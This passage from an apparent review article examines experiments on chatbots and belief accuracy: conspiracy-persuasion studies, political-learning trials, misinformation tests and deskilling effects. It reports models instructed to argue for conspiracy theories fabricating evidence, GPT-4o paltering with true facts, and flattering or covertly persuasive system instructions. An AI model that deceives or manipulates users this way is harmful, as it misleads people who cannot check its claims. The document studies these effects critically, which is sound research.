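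### The same model on the other side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned the model to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. Participants could send up to ten messages, then rated the theory again. The studies had no control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

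In three of the four studies, the researchers told the models they could invent evidence. They then ran the models' factual claims through an automated fact-checker with web access. The last column shows how many of the checkable claims in favour of a conspiracy theory the fact-checker rated false.

| Study and model | Participants | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
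|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true information | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4. Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

(The other model in Study 4, GPT-5.2, mostly would not argue for conspiracy theories.)

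By the same automated check, 91% of the theories were false and 2% were true, so a model was nearly always wrong when it argued for a theory and right when it argued against one. When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about equally persuasive in both roles. Given the margins of error, any average advantage for the truth was at most about 1 point in the first study and 3.6 points in the second. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard GPT-4o complied with requests to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time.

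This result counts against the evidence reading as it stands, because the false side should have been less persuasive if people could tell good evidence from bad. A modified version still fits, in which people respond to whatever looks like evidence and cannot check it during the conversation. For example, one participant's rating of the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, calling the mechanism "truth-blind from the receiver's side". In practice, this comes close to the push reading, at least for people who started out undecided.

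Large changes in belief favoured the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If we count only a move that large as following the advice, the d′ for telling right advice from wrong is 0.48, similar to what people managed with short AI verdicts. Small moves were more common when the model argued for the theory. In Study 4, too, large falls were more common than large rises. The rating scale may explain part of this, because the average starting belief in the first study was 55, which left more room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

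In exploratory analyses, participants who heard arguments for one conspiracy theory also came to believe others more, while those who heard arguments against one came to believe others less. This spillover fits the push reading and makes the 2024 spillover look even more like a shift in people's general readiness to believe in conspiracies.

### Trust in the model, and what people would post

Being misled did not make participants suspicious. In the first study, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model had argued for a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it had argued against one. Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), found them more informative and thought the model less adversarial. They considered both versions about equally unbiased. In the second study the ratings of the arguments followed the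 same pattern, but chance could explain the difference in trust. (One sentence in the paper, about all four studies combined, gives the better ratings to the model that argued against the theories. It contradicts the abstract and the separate results, and is probably a slip.)

The misleading model's task may have been easier because it argued for theories that participants had picked as partly credible, while the honest model argued against them. Whatever the reason, participants' impressions of the misleading model did not help them notice that it was wrong.

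Trust in AI also did not make people more discerning. Those who trusted it more at the start moved further in whichever direction the model argued, so trust increases both the benefit of a truthful assistant and the harm from a deceptive one. Frequent users of AI moved less.

Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In Study 4, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, willingness to share a supporting post rose by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance, and with Gemini it did not clearly change.

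The imbalance also appeared among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's position, so it must have a source other than belief change. People may hesitate to spread something that could be false, which would show good judgment. Or they may not want to be seen endorsing any conspiracy theory, true or false. The study included almost no true theories, so there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

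### Corrections after the deception

The researchers debriefed participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory. These participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then had a second conversation, in which a new instance of GPT-4o went through the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the chemtrails example, the rating dropped from 99 to 10.

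On average, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, leaving participants 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. A false belief that a chatbot has just created is evidently not hard to remove. But participants who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12 to 13 points below their starting level, so those who were misled and then corrected finished with more belief than they might have had. This may be because the correction was narrower, dealing with particular false claims.

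This result fits both readings. The participants had received better evidence and learned that some of the earlier evidence was invented, but they had also received a second round of persuasion in the opposite direction. In Study 4, the researchers corrected the false claims on both sides, and participants who had heard arguments against their theory kept their lower belief. This doesn't settle which reading is right either, because a correction can remove an invented detail and leave in place the claim that the theory is false. Participants gave all these ratings right after the correction, so it is unknown how long its effect lasts.

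### Restricting the model to true statements

In Study 3, the researchers no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before. The effect of arguments for them fell by more than 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6.

There were two reasons for the 7.3-point loss. First, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these conversations it often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. Second, when it did argue for the theory, its case was weaker and had only 64% of its former effect. By my rough division, weaker arguments account for about 4 of the points lost and the failed attempts for about 3, although the paper's discussion attributes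 more of the loss to the failed attempts.

GPT-4o could mislead with true statements, a practice known as paltering, by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A user who checked every statement in such a conversation could find nearly all of them correct and still end up believing something false.

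GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had a similar restriction, although its instructions in Study 4 allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63%, and openly refused in 16%. Participants moved in the direction GPT-5.2 mostly argued, and their belief fell by 14 points.

The results under this restriction restore some support for the evidence reading. Once the model had to rely on true statements, the true side had the advantage, as we would expect if people respond to reasons and there are more good reasons to believe what is true. But the participants were no better at judging arguments than those in the earlier studies. The advantage came from a change to the assistant, as we would expect on the push reading.

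A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assistant. Let *q* be the share of claims on which it argues for the correct answer, *r* the number of points by which a correct argument moves belief, and *w* the number of points by which an incorrect one does. If arguments about true claims work as well as arguments about false ones, which these studies hardly tested, then:

Change in discernment score = 2[*qr* − (1 − *q*)*w*]

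The table uses 12 points for both *r* and *w* when the model is allowed to invent evidence. When it isn't, the table uses the results of Study 3, which are 11 points for *r* and 4.6 for *w*.

| Share of claims on which the assistant argues for the correct answer | Free to invent evidence | Only true statements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +19 | +19 |
| 50% | 0 | +6 |
| 30% | −10 | 0 |

An assistant that nearly always argues for the right side improves discernment by the same amount with or without the restriction. The restriction matters when the assistant often argues for the wrong side, by mistake or because someone told it to.

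## Learning political facts from a chatbot

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told a model which side to argue, but most people who ask a chatbot about politics only want information. Three experiments published in 2025 tested more ordinary ways of encountering a chatbot: looking up a topic, reading a short reply among other people's posts, and reading the news. In the first two, participants came to believe true statements more and false statements less, which a general shift towards belief or doubt cannot explain. In the third, chatbot users felt better informed but reportedly became worse at recognising misinformation.

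### Chatbots compared with internet search

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults conducted just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of the chatbot users had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, and 87% of them thought the answers were accurate. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people to test how such use affects beliefs.

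Participants rated their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Eight statements were true and eight were false. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the others used a search engine. Afterward, they rated all the statements again, and the two topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

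After the research, participants believed the true statements more and the false ones less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that beliefs changed in the same direction on the other two topics, but by less.

Luettgau and colleagues analysed the ratings with an ordered-logistic model, which is closely related to signal detection theory. The distance between true and false statements on the model's agreement scale is a form of sensitivity, and separate terms capture any general shift in belief. This distance grew by 0.26 more on researched topics than on the others, with a margin of error from 0.19 to 0.32. Dividing by 1.8, the standard deviation of the logistic distribution the model assumes, gives a gain in d′ of about 0.14.

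That is much smaller than the 0.6 that human fact-checks added in the experiment with forty headlines, but participants in that experiment saw a verdict on each headline. Participants in this study looked into a whole topic, and whether a particular statement came up depended on what they asked.

The chatbots did about as well as search engines. The gain was 0.02 larger with a chatbot, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 either way would be negligible, and they treat the fact that the margin of error covers that whole range as support for equality. But to demonstrate equality, the margin of error would have to lie inside the range. The gain with chatbots could have been about a third smaller than with search engines, or half larger. Chatbot users finished sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average instead of 19.8.

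Participants' opinions on the topics they researched also moved in a progressive direction, again by about the same amount with either tool. Such a shift can make some statements easier to believe, whether or not they are true. But the researchers had balanced the statements politically, so the shift should not have widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones much.

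In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar result in two nationally representative experiments, one on American crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google.

Chatbots and search engines have become more alike since these trials. Luettgau and colleagues note that chatbots now usually search the web, and that most search engines show AI-generated summaries.

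### Models told to persuade or flatter

In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions hidden from participants. One version had to support whatever the participant already believed about the issue. Another had to argue persuasively for a randomly chosen side, which matched the participant's own half the time. Neither was measurably worse than ordinary GPT-4o at raising belief in true statements relative to false ones. The difference was 0.03, with an uncertainty range from −0.06 to 0.12.

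This does not necessarily conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which GPT-4o moved people by about 12 points in whichever direction it argued, because the trial's main measure could not have detected that kind of persuasion. Suppose the persuasive version pushed half the participants towards the truth, widening the gap by 0.2, and pushed the other half away from it, narrowing the gap by 0.2. The average change would be zero, although every participant had moved. The flattering version has the same problem, because it supported right beliefs as well as wrong ones.

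These instructions did not reduce political knowledge on average, but they may still have swayed participants. To find out, the researchers would have to compare each participant's change in belief with the side the model took. They would also need to know how often that side was relevant to the facts tested, since the instructions concerned a view on the issue and the test concerned particular statements about it.

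### Personalised replies among other people's posts

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, put 1,265 Americans into small simulated social networks in the weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and wrote their reasons. They then saw three short posts about the statement and could change their rating. In the control group, all three posts came from other participants, while in the treatment group, one came from a bot. Finally, they chose three accounts to follow. Participants went through this cycle three times, with a new statement on the same topic each time.

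The bot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave it each statement with the correct verdict, so it did not have to work out what was true. It searched more than 70,000 news articles for support and wrote up to four sentences in the first person. Another program used the participant's age, politics, personality and similar details to predict which news sources they would prefer and whether the bot should stress the credibility of the sources, empathy or the weight of the evidence.

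There were 12 statements, of which four were true and eight false. One of the false ones was that the United States does not produce the most oil in the world. The paper's supplement gives separate results for a "true condition" and a "false condition". These names refer to the truth of the statement, and the bot was right in both. The researchers scored any movement towards the truth as negative, so a negative score means a rise in belief when the statement was true and a fall when it was false. Converted into changes in belief, in points on the five-point scale, the results were:

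| | With the bot | Without the bot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | +0.34 | +0.11 | +0.23 |
| False statements | −0.37 | −0.09 | −0.27 |

(One table in the main paper swaps the labels of the two groups. The text and the supplement agree that the group with the bot moved further.)

The gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones grew by about 0.5 points more than in the control group. If participants had only become more or less believing, belief in both would have moved the same way.

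Belief in true statements rose about as much as belief in false ones fell. The average of the two differences is −0.02, with a margin of error from roughly −0.07 to 0.03, so there was almost no general shift toward belief or skepticism. If belief in false statements had fallen much further than belief in true ones rose, participants would have become more skeptical as well as more discriminating.

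The paper's main result could not have shown this on its own. Participants moved an average of 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it, but each participant's average covers two false statements and one true one. Believing all three less would therefore count as progress. If participants had lowered every rating by a quarter of a point, they would have appeared to move 0.08 points towards the truth.

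Participants gave their second rating with the bot's post in view, so the improvement was in assisted sensitivity. They may not have judged the bot's arguments at all. Because the bot was always right, they would have produced the same figures by moving a fixed distance towards its position. Some of its arguments were also poor. To dispute the claim that American population trends had never recovered from COVID-19, the bot in one post cited reports that the pandemic was receding, and in another it rebutted a different statement.

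A chatbot that doesn't have the correct answers would help users less. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini was 69.0% accurate on questions about emerging news. GPT-5 was 85.0% accurate, more than 10 points behind the best model. If a chatbot with 69% accuracy shifted users' beliefs as much when it was wrong as when it was right, the gap would grow by about 0.2 points instead of 0.5.

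The experiment also can't show what personalisation contributed, because no group saw a non-personalised bot with the same facts. No group saw a human post that was always correct, either.

Proma and colleagues report a second effect, on whom participants chose to follow. About 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once. The group also seemed to choose more accurate people to follow, which would be a sign of better judgment. The people they followed had an average error of 1.55 on a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group.

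However, the calculation favours the treatment group because it leaves out the most accurate account each participant followed. For participants who followed the bot, this removes the bot and keeps both people, while for the control group it removes the best of three people. If those three people had errors of 1, 2 and 3, the control participant's average error would be 2.5. A participant who followed the bot and two people of the same average accuracy would have an average error of 2. The groups could therefore differ by as much as they did in the experiment even if they chose people equally well.

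### Feeling better informed in the United States and India

In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala tested about 900 people in the United States and India, in English, Spanish or Hindi. Participants received political news in one of four ways. Two groups read a static list of articles, one from Google News and the other from a ChatGPT-4o news search. The other two groups talked to a chatbot, Meta's Llama 3.1, that drew on articles from one of those sources. The chatbot acted as a tutor, discussing a party's policies and achievements on an assigned issue.

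Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, summarise the result. People who used a chatbot reported more confidence and larger gains in knowledge than people who got the same content as a list, yet they scored lower on misinformation discernment. The figures in the original supplement tell a less simple story. Relative to readers of the Google News list, in standard deviations, they are:

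| | Confidence | Gain in knowledge | Misinformation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List from ChatGPT search | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Chatbot with articles from ChatGPT search | +0.19 | +0.41 | −0.19 |
| Chatbot with articles from Google News | +0.18 | +0.33 | −0.06 |

Only one difference in misinformation scores, −0.19, is statistically significant. It is between users of a chatbot with ChatGPT's articles and readers of a list of Google's, so both the format and the articles differ. When the articles came from the same source, chatbot users scored only about 0.05 lower than list readers, a difference that chance could easily explain. By contrast, confidence and reported knowledge rose with the chatbot whichever articles it used, but hardly rose when only the articles in the list changed.

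The chatbot format therefore seems to have made people feel better informed, while most of the fall in the misinformation score was associated with ChatGPT's choice of articles. *The News with ChatGPT*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, reports that ChatGPT's news search returned less relevant and more controversial material than Google News in an audit of 592,008 articles from eleven countries. That difference may explain the association.

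Even the direction of the misinformation result is not quite certain. One table in the supplement calls the score "susceptibility" and another calls it "discernment". The two are evidently the same score, because averaging the second table's results for men and women roughly reproduces the first table's figures. If a high score means susceptibility, −0.19 is an improvement. It is probably a loss of discernment, since both written summaries describe it that way. But *The News with ChatGPT* also reports that discernment fell more among participants who were not men, and the second table matches this only if a high score means susceptibility.

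The score also can't separate sensitivity from the response threshold, because it is a single number and the tables do not show belief in true and false items separately. If it is an ordinary discernment score, a fall probably reflects lower sensitivity, but if it covers only false items, a fall could just as well reflect greater credulity.

### What the chatbot had and had not discussed

The three experiments differ most in how close the chatbot came to the claims in the test.

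| Experiment | Comparison group | Claims in the test | Had the chatbot discussed them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | People using a search engine, plus two topics each person did not research | 8 true and 8 false | The topic, yes; a given statement only if the participant raised it |
| Proma and colleagues | People who saw only other participants' posts | 4 true and 8 false, three per person | Yes, each one, always correctly |
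| Jaidka and Furniturewala | Readers of a list of news articles | One combined misinformation score | Probably not, since it discussed party policy |

The gain was clearest when the chatbot had correctly judged the exact statement that participants rated. It was smaller when participants had looked into the topic, and there was no clear gain when the conversation was about something else. This pattern is consistent with people learning particular facts from a chatbot without getting better at judging claims in general. However, the experiments also differ in country, model, test and comparison group, so the pattern is only suggestive.

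The comparison groups matter just as much. Search is a demanding comparison because it also informs people, so a chatbot that only matches it may still be useful. People in the control group of the network experiment had only one another's opinions to go on, so almost any accurate source would have helped them more.

### Becoming surer without becoming more accurate

Confidence is separate from both sensitivity (d′) and the threshold (c). A user might judge 65% of claims correctly and be, on average, 65% sure of his answers. If a conversation leaves him 80% sure but no more accurate, he has become overconfident by 15 points. His yes-or-no answers may be the same as before, in which case his d′ and c are also unchanged.

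This can happen when the AI simply agrees with the user. Wu and colleagues distinguish cases in which an AI reverses a user's view from "reinforcement", in which it agrees with the user and he then holds the view more strongly. Reinforcement leaves his answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The flattering version of GPT-4o in the British trial had instructions to give this kind of support.

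On a rating scale, greater confidence can look like greater sensitivity, because more confident people give more extreme ratings, like the reader in the model by Higham and colleagues who answered mostly with 1s and 7s. Participants in the network experiment who saw the bot were more likely to say they felt better informed, so some of their half-point gain may reflect greater confidence. Confidence probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because it moves people's ratings towards the truth only if they were already leaning the right way. The area under the ROC curve would help show how much of the gain came from confidence.

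Chatbots do not always inflate confidence. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for California's November 2024 referendums. They randomly assigned voters to use either it or an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than those who used the digital guide. Taylor and Richey found that ChatGPT users were confident in what they had learned, but not noticeably more confident than Google users. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with language models, accordingly measures changes in knowledge and confidence separately.

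Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the purpose of the conversation determines whether people become more or less confident. In the American and Indian news experiment, the chatbot summarised material and people became more confident. In their later experiment on correcting false captions, the chatbot challenged people with counter-evidence, and participants in India became slightly less sure of their judgments.

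## What users can do once the assistant is gone

In most experiments so far, people judged claims with an assistant's answer in front of them, or soon after discussing the same claim with it. But people also come across many claims when they aren't using an assistant. To find out whether using one has made people better at judging those claims, researchers have to test how well they tell true claims from false ones without it, preferably after some delay.

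Two experiments from 2026 tested users without the assistant after they had used it, and both reported a decline. One followed 67 people for four weeks, and the other retested about 2,100 people in three countries after a week. Neither shows that people lost a skill they had before. Together with other controlled evidence, the results fit better with the explanation that people learned little they could apply to new claims.

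### Four weeks of checking news with GPT-4o

The four-week experiment is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, by Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Participants in the United States and Britain did three sessions of about 40 minutes, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. They judged photographs with headlines, some from real news and some generated by AI. Each session had three steps:

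1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same four items with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds each, then judged them again. The chatbot could look up the headlines on the web, and its instructions were to persuade people of the right answer.
3. They judged four new items alone.

The conversations raised accuracy by 22, 15 and 26 percentage points in the three sessions, or 21 on average. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. The assistant was unusually reliable because the researchers had removed the six items it misjudged in testing.

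Accuracy on the new items fell by 7.7 points per session. By week 4 it was 15.3 points lower than after the first session, a fall too large to attribute to chance. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by 12.9 points per session, or about 26 points in all. Accuracy on real items fell by 1.5 points per session, which is indistinguishable from no change.

### What happened to sensitivity and the threshold

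Let "real" be the positive answer, so that H is the share of real items that participants called real and F is the share of fake items that they called real. H stayed about the same and F rose. Only the terms with F then change in the two formulas:

change in d′ = −(change in z(F))

change in c = −(change in z(F)) / 2

So d′ fell, and c moved towards "real" by half as much. The table uses invented starting levels to show how this differs from a change in d′ or c alone.

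| | Real items called real | Fake items called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first session | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| More fakes pass, real items unaffected | 75% | 51% | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Only the threshold falls | 92% | 51% | 1.35 | −0.70 |
| Only sensitivity falls | 62% | 38% | 0.61 | 0.00 |

If participants had only become more willing to answer "real", their accuracy on real items would have risen by about 17 points. The experiment's margin of error for that change runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 9. This counts against the idea that only their willingness to answer "real" changed, but the evidence is weaker if accuracy on real items started high. From 90%, the expected rise would be only about 8 points, which is within the margin of error.

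A fall in sensitivity alone also fits the data poorly. If the threshold had stayed midway between the two curves, accuracy would have fallen equally on real and fake items, but the two slopes differ by nearly three times the standard error of their difference.

The fall in c could have occurred even if participants kept the same standards. If fakes began to look more convincing, their curve would move up, which would raise the midpoint from which c is measured and so lower c.

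### Other explanations for the decline

The experiment had no group that judged the same items over four weeks without a chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. The researchers acknowledge this and name fatigue as a possible cause. Participants had up to 36 rounds of conversation before each final test. By the third session, some may have stopped looking closely and judged most pictures to be real, which would hurt accuracy on fakes much more than on real items.

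The items may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers spread 49 items across the three sessions, and without a control group they cannot tell whether the later fakes were harder to spot. Part of the 15.3-point fall could also be a return to normal. The fall is measured from the test after the first session, when participants had just spent about half an hour talking about fakes and may have been unusually alert.

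The experiment was also small. Each session had only four new items, too few to estimate one person's d′ with any precision, and judging from the statistical tests, the three final tests together produced only about 650 usable judgments. Of the 105 people who signed up, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The analysis compares the same 67 people over time, so dropout alone can't explain the decline, but those 67 may not be typical.

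The judgments that participants made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because participants were fresh and, in the later sessions, two weeks had passed since their last conversation. Accuracy on these items was 3.4 points higher at week 2 than at week 0, and 6.8 points lower at week 4. The margin of error for the week-4 change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so accuracy may not have declined.

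The researchers suggest that people partly recovered between sessions, because accuracy fell less at the start of sessions than at the end. But the 8.5-point difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a public summary, says that some people "got worse the more they used AI chatbots", which goes further than the data. Everyone had the same three sessions, so the experiment compared earlier judgments with later ones, not lighter use with heavier use.

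### Miscaptioned photographs in three countries

Jaidka and colleagues did include a control group in their experiment, which ran in the United States, India and Singapore. They used genuine photographs with false captions. One photograph showed a 2020 Amish parade in Ohio in support of Donald Trump, and its caption claimed that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

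The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group read unrelated news. A second group got links to sources, and a third got a written explanation. The fourth talked to a "Socratic" chatbot, which asked questions before giving a verdict. It guided participants to compare the picture with the caption and the caption with the evidence, check the source, weigh the surrounding evidence and sum up.

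The paper's tables show more than 4,000 people assigned to the four groups. The paper reports about 2,200 participants, but that is the number in a comparison between two groups. About half of all those assigned returned a week later and judged items without help. The results below are in points on the paper's five-point accuracy score.

| Group | Difference from control, immediately | Change relative to control, one week later |
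|---|---|---|
| Links, all countries | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation, all countries | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot, all countries | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Chatbot, United States | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot, India | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| Chatbot, Singapore | +0.07 | −0.15 |

The chatbot's immediate gain was statistically significant but very small, at 0.097 standard deviations. The gains from links and the written explanation could be due to chance, and so could the chatbot's lead over the written explanation. All three treatments made people slightly less willing to share the false claims, by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations.

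A week later, the chatbot group had lost 0.100 scale points relative to the control group (p = .090). The earlier gain of 0.097 standard deviations equals about 0.06 scale points, so the loss would leave the group about 0.04 points below the control group. The margin of error for the change over that week runs from about −0.22 to +0.02 points. The experiment is therefore too imprecise to show whether the gain simply wore off or participants ended up worse than if they had never used the chatbot.

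Jaidka and colleagues stress that the loss was greatest for the chatbot group, smaller for the written explanation group and absent for the links group. But the immediate gains came in the same order, so we would expect this pattern if temporary gains fade.

The differences between countries are also weak evidence. The declines in India and Singapore are not statistically significant on this measure, and a test for differences between countries found none. India does show a clear decline of 0.53 points when the baseline is only the last false item from the first session. But participants had just had help with that item, so part of the decline must come from losing that help.

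### A score that general skepticism can raise

Participants rated how truthful and how fake each item seemed, both from 1 to 5. For a false item, the score is the average of the "fake" rating and 6 minus the "truthful" rating. For a true item, it is the average of the "truthful" rating and 6 minus the "fake" rating. A participant's overall score is the average over all the items.

The paper argues that this score "cannot be inflated by a participant who simply rates every claim as accurate". That is right if most of the items are false, but then a participant can inflate it by rating every claim as fake. Suppose a participant becomes more skeptical of everything, lowering each "truthful" rating by *s* points and raising each "fake" rating by *s*. If a share *f* of the items is false, the score changes by:

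*s* × (2*f* − 1)

If ratings of every item shift *s* points towards "fake", the score doesn't change when half the items are true and half are false. It rises by two-thirds of *s* when five of the six items are false, and by *s* when all six are. The chatbot's entire immediate gain could then come from a shift of 0.06 points.

The paper gives no count of true and false items for either session. It twice describes all six items in the first session as fake or as misinformation, but its scoring rules also cover true items, and it says that participants in the treatment groups were told they had seen "many true and false news" items. It identifies the follow-up items only by image number.

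The mix of true and false items affects the decline as much as the gain. If nearly all the items were false both times, the whole pattern could come from users raising their threshold for believing an item after the conversation and returning to their usual one within a week. If the follow-up had more true items than the first session, the score would fall even if users stayed just as skeptical. For example, a shift of 0.06 points toward disbelief would raise the score by 0.06 when every item is false and by nothing when half are true. The control group would not correct for this, because its threshold had not moved.

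### Claims the chatbot had not discussed

Jaidka and colleagues compared follow-up items repeated from the first session with items new to the participant, to see whether the chatbot had affected judgment more generally. In India, the chatbot group's judgment declined by a similar amount on both, which the researchers call "suggestive of a negative transfer effect". The conversations may have made people worse at judging claims they had never discussed.

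The calculation makes that conclusion hard to support. It subtracts each participant's score in the first session, which the chatbot had helped to raise, from their score on a new item a week later. A participant who learned no general skill would score lower without the chatbot's help, even if they judged new items as well as the control group did. The study would show negative transfer only if the chatbot group did worse than the control group on the new items.

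The other two countries don't show the same pattern. In Singapore, scores fell only on repeated items and rose slightly on new ones. In the United States, the chatbot made no clear difference on new items. Participants also judged items later in the follow-up, after another round of fact-checking. On those items, the chatbot group scored 0.12 points lower than the control group in India, 0.03 lower in Singapore and 0.42 higher in the United States, but chance could explain all three differences.

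### Lost skill or no learning

If using an assistant weakens a skill, its users should do worse on new claims than similar people who never used one, but if they merely learn nothing, they should do equally well. Churina and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment with the fact-checking system Althea. They randomly assigned people to receive an AI summary with a verdict, to explore the evidence with the AI's guidance, or to read unrelated news. A fourth group, recruited later, checked the claims by searching on their own.

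Participants were much better at telling true from false while they had the system. With the AI summary, they were right about the two true claims 93% of the time on average, compared with 51% in the control group, and about the six false claims 81% of the time, compared with 59%. (The other two claims were partly true.) A general shift toward belief or disbelief can't explain gains on both true and false claims.

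Ten days later, participants judged five new claims without the system:

| Group | Correct on new claims |
|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 61.4% |
| AI summary | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with AI | 58.7% |
| Own search | 77.1% |

The differences between the first three groups have margins of error of roughly 8 points either way, so a loss as large as the 15 points in the four-week study would probably have shown up, but a loss of a few points might not. These accuracy figures can't rule out a shift in people's threshold for judging a claim true, but they suggest that people didn't learn from one session, rather than that they lost skill.

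The 77.1% scored by people who had searched on their own is weak evidence that unaided practice works. People were not randomly assigned to that group, and only 45.8% of them returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session, so they were already good at the task and did not measurably improve. When Churina and colleagues removed the group's best scorers to account for the higher dropout, its average fell to between 63% and 67%, and its lead was no longer statistically significant.

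### Missed practice and giving up

Research on learning gives stronger evidence that people who lose an assistant can be worse off than people who never had one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In two, participants solved fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it had already been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

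In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, and the control group solved 74%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left the control group with stronger participants.

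The second experiment used a test before the practice to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the AI also did worse than the control group once it was gone.

Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because people do not forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had practised on its own, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. The AI group may also have stopped trying as hard. In the first experiment, it skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the control group. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could be due to chance.

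Reduced effort could also explain why accuracy in the four-week news study fell more clearly right after the conversations than at the start of the next session. But people who give up on judging a headline still believe or doubt it, so less effort can change their threshold for believing as well as their sensitivity. The fraction experiments can't show which way the threshold would move, because a person who gives up on a fraction leaves it unsolved.

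Longer studies of education had similar results. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. In another, by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed a lasting disadvantage. These students were learning new material, so the results show that they learned less, not that they lost an ability they already had.

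The closest evidence of a lost skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who found that experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting growths on their own after a period of working with AI. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

### Whether guiding questions help

If people learn little because the assistant does the work, an assistant that asks questions might teach them more. MIT Media Lab concludes this from the four-week study, saying that focused questions were linked to better unassisted judgment and ready answers to worse judgment.

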